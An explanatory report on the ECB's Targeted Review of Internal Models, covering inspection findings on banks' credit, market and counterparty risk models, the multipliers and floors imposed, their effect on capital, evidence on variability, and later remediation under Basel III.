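The lighter review of governance compared 55 banks and recorded 639 deviations and 45 findings. A deviation was a practice that departed from the principles in the ECB's guide, while a finding was a breach of existing rules. All 55 banks had deviations, but only 21 received a formal decision over breaches. The ECB judged that most banks met the broad requirements then in force but fell short of upcoming, stricter standards.

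Internal validation, a bank's own independent testing of its models, accounted for 14 of the 45 findings, more than any other area. In its letter of November 2019, the ECB gave examples from the 21 banks. Five could not show that they had back-tested some of their models every year by comparing predictions with outcomes. Four did not strictly separate the staff who validated models from those who developed or monitored them, and three had too few resources for robust validation. Six had no policy on model changes or had failed to notify their supervisor of a material change.

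The deviations were more widespread. Among the 55 banks, 62% had no formal process for re-rating borrowers after introducing a new model, so old and new ratings could coexist. At 31% of banks, internal audit had not reviewed some of the rating systems, and 13% of banks had not identified model risk (the risk of losses from a faulty model) as material.

The ECB considered governance faults a secondary cause of differences in risk-weighted assets but could not demonstrate this. The low-default models that banks had not recalibrated since 2008-09 give some reason to doubt that these faults were only secondary, because regular back-testing should show when estimated default probabilities fall below actual default rates.

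### Market risk

The market-risk inspections produced 240 findings on how banks calculated VaR and stressed VaR, which applies the same calculation to a period of market turmoil. About 60% of the 31 banks had a high-severity finding in this area. Common faults included missing risk factors, badly cleaned price data and approximate pricing of complex products, all of which can hide losses. For example, if a bank wrongly removes an extreme price move as a data error, its VaR may fall.

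Banks differed even in how they defined VaR. Nineteen used historical simulation, which applies past price changes to a bank's current positions and ranks the resulting losses. With 250 daily results, the loss exceeded on 1% of days lies between the second and third worst. A bank that picks the third worst will usually report a lower VaR than one that picks the second. Across all methods, the ECB found that eight banks used a definition that led to lower capital requirements than the simplified approach in the first version of its guide, and eight used a more conservative one.

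Regulatory back-testing is meant to detect a VaR that is too low. The bank counts the days on which its loss exceeded VaR, and too many such days raise its capital requirement. Inspectors recorded 159 findings on back-testing. Banks must leave fees, commissions and net interest income out of the daily result, but many included them or had not clearly defined them. This income can offset trading losses and so reduce the number of days counted.

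A further 120 findings concerned models for the incremental risk charge, which covers the risk that the issuer of a bond in the trading book defaults or is downgraded. Of the 19 models, 11 assumed PDs below 0.01% for some issuers, typically governments with very good ratings but sometimes companies. With a PD of zero, the simulation never produces a default, so the bank holds no capital against one. A very low PD may be right for the safest governments, but the ECB objected that banks had often not justified it. The ECB also reported that PDs for the same or similar issuers varied materially between banks. Just over 80% of the banks with these models received a high-severity finding on them.

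### Counterparty credit risk

All eight banks with counterparty-risk models had findings on both validation and governance, and five had high-severity findings on validation. The ECB found that model developers were still mainly responsible for back-testing and checking the pricing functions, and that validators at four banks did not challenge this work enough. Back-testing gave unsatisfactory results at five banks, especially for credit and equity derivatives.

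Some modelling faults directly reduced the estimated exposure. When a counterparty defaults, the bank needs time to close out the trades, and their value can move against it between the last exchange of collateral and the close-out. Some banks assumed a shorter period than the regulatory minimum, which left less time for losses to build up in the simulation. Others overestimated the value of the collateral they held.

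## Corrective measures, the effect on capital and the evidence on variability

A finding could change a bank's capital requirement only after the ECB had turned the finding into a measure. The measure depended on whether the bank had broken a binding rule and whether it might be holding too little capital.

A recommendation has no legal force and no deadline. The ECB used recommendations where a bank departed from guidance or from rules that were not yet binding, such as the EBA's discount rate for recoveries. An obligation is a binding order to remedy a breach by a deadline, and the ECB can withdraw permission for the model if the bank misses that deadline. A limitation restricts or adjusts the model while the bank works on the linked obligation. The limitation ends only when the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has met the obligation.

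Obligations usually required a change where the law is precise, as it is on default rates. A bank that had pooled its years of default data, for example, had to recalculate the average. Where the law leaves the method to the bank, the ECB more often told the bank to justify its choice or change it. A bank that used only the last five years of defaults could try to show that those years were representative. Some obligations required only further analysis or better documentation. According to the ECB's project report, more than 40% of obligations had a deadline of 12 to 18 months after the decision, a quarter had a shorter deadline, and the rest had a longer one.

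The ECB counted 253 decisions on the on-site investigations, including 59 second decisions. When the project closed after the pandemic pause, 55 were still in preparation. Of the 253, 74% contained at least one limitation and 30% approved a material model change.

### Multipliers and floors

The most common limitation for credit risk was a multiplier or add-on for PD, which made up 22% of all the adjustments. Multipliers and add-ons for LGD made up 17%, as did minimum RWA for loans already in default. Almost 65% of the PD multipliers were between 1.1 and 1.2, and more than 60% of the LGD multipliers were between 1.05 and 1.1. For low-default portfolios, though, almost 17% of the LGD multipliers were above 1.5.

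To set a multiplier, the ECB needed an estimate of how wrong the model was. For many low-default LGD models it could not make one, because the data were too sparse and the faults too numerous, so it set a floor on LGD at the standard values of the foundation approach. If it also doubted the bank's estimates of the amount outstanding at default, it applied the floor to RWA instead, at the level the foundation approach would give. About 36% of the decisions on low-default portfolios contained one of these floors. In a few cases the ECB also doubted the PDs and set the floor at the level the standardised approach would give.

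The table shows three such limitations applied to the corporate loan from the first section, which has a PD of 1% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

| Limitation | Risk weight before | Risk weight after | Increase in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD multiplied by 1.2 | 98% | 104% | 7% |
| LGD of 45% multiplied by 1.1 | 98% | 108% | 10% |
| LGD of 30% raised to a floor of 45% | 65% | 98% | 50% |

A floor can therefore raise a bank's capital requirement far more than a typical multiplier does. The ECB still considered a floor milder than withdrawing permission for the model, because the bank could choose between repairing the model and moving to a simpler approach.

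For market risk, the ECB adjusted the factor by which banks multiply VaR to get their capital requirement. EU law sets a minimum factor of 3 and lets the supervisor raise it for a weak model. The ECB replaced case-by-case increases with a common method based on the number and severity of a bank's unresolved findings. The average increase across 30 banks was 0.63 for VaR and 0.65 for stressed VaR. A bank with the average VaR increase would use a factor of 3.63, making its requirement 21% higher than at the minimum.

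That 21% overstates what TRIM added, because some banks already had an increase from earlier supervision. The factor rose from its previous level at half the banks, by about 0.5 on average, and stayed the same or fell at the other half. Eight banks ended up with a lower factor for VaR.

### The effect on capital

The ECB estimated that limitations and approved model changes raised the RWA of the inspected models from €2,248 billion to €2,523 billion, an increase of €275 billion or 12%. At the 8% minimum ratio, that corresponds to €22 billion of capital. Credit risk accounted for more than 90% of the increase.

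The ECB gave three figures for the resulting fall in the CET1 ratio, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

- 71 for the average bank, counting each bank equally
- 51 for the median bank, with half of the banks losing more and half less
- 60 for all the banks together, which gives large banks more weight

The average exceeds the median because some banks lost much more than the rest. It also exceeds the combined figure, which suggests that smaller banks tended to lose more. Of the 60 points, low-default portfolios accounted for 39, retail and small-business loans for 17, and market and counterparty risk for two each. According to the ECB's *Taming internal models* (2021), the banks that lost most had severely non-compliant models for important portfolios, while banks that had improved their models in advance lost less.

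A 12% rise in RWA from inspected models can lower a bank's CET1 ratio by less than one percentage point. For example, a hypothetical bank might have €13 billion of CET1 capital and €100 billion of RWA, half of it from inspected models. A 12% increase in that half adds €6 billion of RWA and lowers the ratio from 13.0% to 12.3%. The bank would need another €780 million of capital to restore it.

The €275 billion does not capture TRIM's full effect on capital requirements. It excludes the effect of meeting the obligations, which the ECB could not estimate in advance because it depended on how each bank rebuilt its models. It also excludes the effect of steps banks took before the inspectors arrived: some corrected their models, and others withdrew a request for a model change or asked to return to a simpler approach.

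The figure includes some model changes that banks had requested and that might have gone ahead without TRIM. Many of the estimates used data from the start of the inspection, but the banks' loans had changed by the time the measures took effect.

Limitations are temporary, so the long-run effect could be smaller or larger than €275 billion. For example, if a limitation sets a 45% floor on a bank's LGD estimates, the floor no longer applies once the bank repairs its model. Its RWA then fall if the new estimate is 35% and rise further if it is 50%.

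The ECB (2021) overstated the evidence when its press release on the results attributed the fall in capital ratios to banks having held more risk than they had estimated. The inspectors could show an underestimate for the pooled default rates, but for many of the low-default LGD models, the ECB imposed a floor because nobody could produce a reliable figure. That is a good reason to require more capital, but it does not establish that the original estimate was too low.

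### Whether variability fell

In the same press release, the ECB stated that TRIM had reduced the variability in RWA that does not come from differences in risk. Much of the project report's support for this claim consists of hypothetical examples. They show how an error such as pooling default rates creates differences between banks, but not how far the actual differences shrank.

The report's main measurement is of LGD for large companies and financial institutions. The ECB took the average LGDs that banks had reported to the EBA for the end of 2019 and worked out how much of each portfolio the inspected models covered. It then recalculated the averages as if the limitations applied. The spread between banks narrowed considerably, especially for unsecured loans, where differences in collateral cannot explain the gaps.

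This is a simulation, and part of the narrowing follows from its assumptions. Wherever the ECB had imposed a floor at foundation values, it assumed an average LGD of 45% on unsecured loans and no effect on secured ones. If three banks' models give LGDs of 30%, 36% and 42% on unsecured loans and all three banks receive the floor, their simulated LGDs all become 45%, even if one bank recovers more from its borrowers. A floor removes differences that reflect risk as well as those that do not, so a narrower spread does not show that the unwarranted differences have gone. The ECB acknowledged that the widespread use of floors drove the reduction and called the results preliminary. The narrowing may also disappear when banks repair their models and return to their own estimates.

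The closest external test is the EBA's annual comparison of banks' models. Its latest credit risk report (EBA, 2026) tracks each bank's average PD and LGD for each type of loan, using a fixed sample of banks from the end of 2015 to June 2025. The spread of PDs narrowed clearly for companies, financial institutions and retail loans secured on property. For companies, the widest range measured, which excludes only the most extreme banks, shrank from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The range for the middle half of banks hardly changed, so the narrowing came from outliers moving closer to the rest.

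The EBA found no clear trend in the variability of LGD estimates, or at most a slight decline. TRIM's inspectors found their most widespread faults in LGD, and the ECB's simulation predicted a marked improvement in LGD for low-default portfolios. The EBA's categories are broader than the simulation's, and LGD also depends on collateral and national insolvency law, but the data still give little support to the claim that TRIM made LGD estimates much more comparable.

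The narrowing of PDs is better evidence for the ECB, but it does not isolate the effect of TRIM. The EBA suggested that the work of regulators and supervisors may explain the narrowing. That work includes the EBA's own programme of stricter modelling rules, which applied to the same banks over much of the same period. The banks' actual risks may also have become more alike. Comparing banks in TRIM with EU banks outside the ECB's supervision would help separate these causes, since both groups had to follow the EBA's rules.

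The same report contains evidence that unwarranted differences remain. The EBA sorted banks into four groups by their average default rate over ten years. PDs were generally higher in the groups with higher default rates, but the groups' PD ranges overlapped widely, and the EBA concluded that underlying risk alone did not appear to justify the variation in PDs. For corporate loans, the ratio of lending to collateral explained only 15% of the variation in LGD.

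National supervisors and the ECB also assessed the estimates that deviated from the EBA's benchmarks. In several portfolios, they considered about 10 to 13% of estimates unjustifiably low. They rarely considered more than 5% unjustifiably high, so the remaining errors still tend to reduce capital requirements.

The results for the level of PDs are more reassuring. For every type of loan, average PDs were above the average default rate of the previous ten years, whereas the German banks that Behn and colleagues studied had reported PDs below actual default rates. But those ten years did not include the financial crisis, and default rates on most retail loans have risen since 2022, in some cases faster than the PDs.

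The comparison a year earlier had similar results. According to an EBA announcement republished by Hungary's central bank, the MNB (2025), the variability of credit RWA was stable over the year but had fallen over the longer term for some types of loan.

Market-risk results are mixed. In a press release on the latest exercises, the EBA (2026) reported that VaR differed little between the 43 participating banks, with dispersion at historically low levels. Dispersion was higher for stressed VaR and for the incremental risk charge, where TRIM had found severe faults at most banks. The ECB's common method for VaR multipliers does not directly affect these results, because it makes the penalty for a weak model consistent but does not make two models give the same VaR for the same positions.

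### Remediation since 2021

The first follow-up figures cover 2021 to early 2023, when 99% of model investigations began with a request from a bank, often to correct faults found in TRIM or to meet the EBA's new rules. The ECB's *Internal models supervision* (2023) reported an average of 17 findings per investigation, a third of them high severity. TRIM investigations had averaged more than 20 findings for each type of risk, with a similar share of high severity. The two sets of investigations covered different models and topics, so the lower count is only weak evidence of improvement.

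Progress varied by topic. Banks had fewer problems with discount rates and repeated defaults, and most had set up a framework for data quality. Inspectors still found severe faults in realised LGD and downturn LGD, and they often judged the period used for a PD estimate unsuitable or poorly justified. About 20% of the model decisions imposed a limitation that reduced the bank's CET1 ratio by more than ten basis points, while more than half had no material effect on capital. These figures exclude decisions taken under TRIM, so they cannot be used to work out how much of the €275 billion has since lapsed.

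Banks were originally due to make most of the changes under the EBA's programme by January 2022. According to the EBA, a significant share of important models broadly complied with the guidelines on PD and LGD in September 2025, but others still needed material changes or were waiting for approval. Supervisors expected some portfolios to comply only during 2026. In its annual report on supervision in 2025, the ECB counted 77 new model investigations that year, mostly about routine model changes and obligations from earlier investigations.

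The ECB has reduced its scrutiny of minor faults. In *Timely remediation for more resilient banks*, Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues (2026) report around 12,000 open supervisory measures of all kinds at the end of 2025, or about 100 per bank, but do not say how many date from TRIM. Banks can now close low-severity measures themselves without submitting documentation. The ECB also scheduled a review of all open measures to start in October 2026, so that supervisors could drop or simplify the follow-up of minor findings.

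In March 2026, the ECB (2026) also announced that it would assess changes to credit-risk models after banks put them into use instead of before. According to Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks capital risk model changes*, the new procedure applies from 1 October 2026, and a material change no longer automatically leads to an on-site investigation.

The ECB limits the benefit of a new model until it has inspected it, to reduce the danger that banks use the faster route to lower their capital requirements. The Spanish text of the announcement, the ECB's *El BCE racionaliza su forma de supervisar los modelos internos* (2026), says that risk weights cannot fall below 98% of their current level after a material change. If a new model would reduce a risk weight from 50% to 40%, the bank must use at least 49% until the inspection. This protects against a sudden fall in capital, but not against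 a model whose current risk weights are already too low.

### The final Basel III rules

The EU has applied most of the final Basel III reforms since January 2025, through Regulation (EU) 2024/1623, but has not yet applied the new market-risk rules. Banks may no longer use their own LGD estimates for financial institutions or for companies with annual sales above €500 million, and must use the foundation or standardised approach instead. The regulation also raises the minimum PD for companies from 0.03% to 0.05%, abolishes operational-risk models and removes the 1.06 factor from the risk-weight formula.

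These restrictions overlap with TRIM's floors. When the ECB published its results, GlobalCapital's *ECB* suggested that the review could bring forward part of the effect of the Basel reforms. The ECB denied in its FAQ that it intended this. Its floors applied only to models with severe faults, and it set them at the foundation values then in force. For unsecured loans to non-financial companies, the value was 45%, higher than the new 40%. In practice, however, a bank with a floor on its lending to large companies still lost the benefit of its own LGD estimates several years early.

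The reforms also add an output floor, which prevents a bank that uses internal models from reporting total RWA below a set percentage of what the standardised approaches would give. Under the version EU legislators adopted in 2024, the percentage starts at 50% in 2025, rises to 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with some transitional relief.

Suppose the invented bank's €100 billion of RWA would be €160 billion under the standardised approaches. At 55%, the floor is €88 billion and has no effect. At 72.5%, it is €116 billion, and the CET1 ratio falls from 13.0% to 11.2%. Raising the bank's modelled RWA to €106 billion, as in the earlier example, would then not change its requirement. For banks in this position, model accuracy will matter less for total capital, although the floor does not make the models more accurate.

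Banks have begun to give up some of their models. The number of rating systems fell by 18% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, according to the ECB's *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025), mainly because banks moved small portfolios to simpler approaches. Until 10 July 2027, a temporary provision lets banks return whole categories of loans to such approaches. By August 2025, at least 15% of IRB banks had asked to use it, and another 25% were discussing it with their supervisors. The EBA recorded a material rise in lending under the foundation approach from 2025. The ECB plans more investigations on its own initiative, but in 2025 it saw no need for another exercise on the scale of TRIM.
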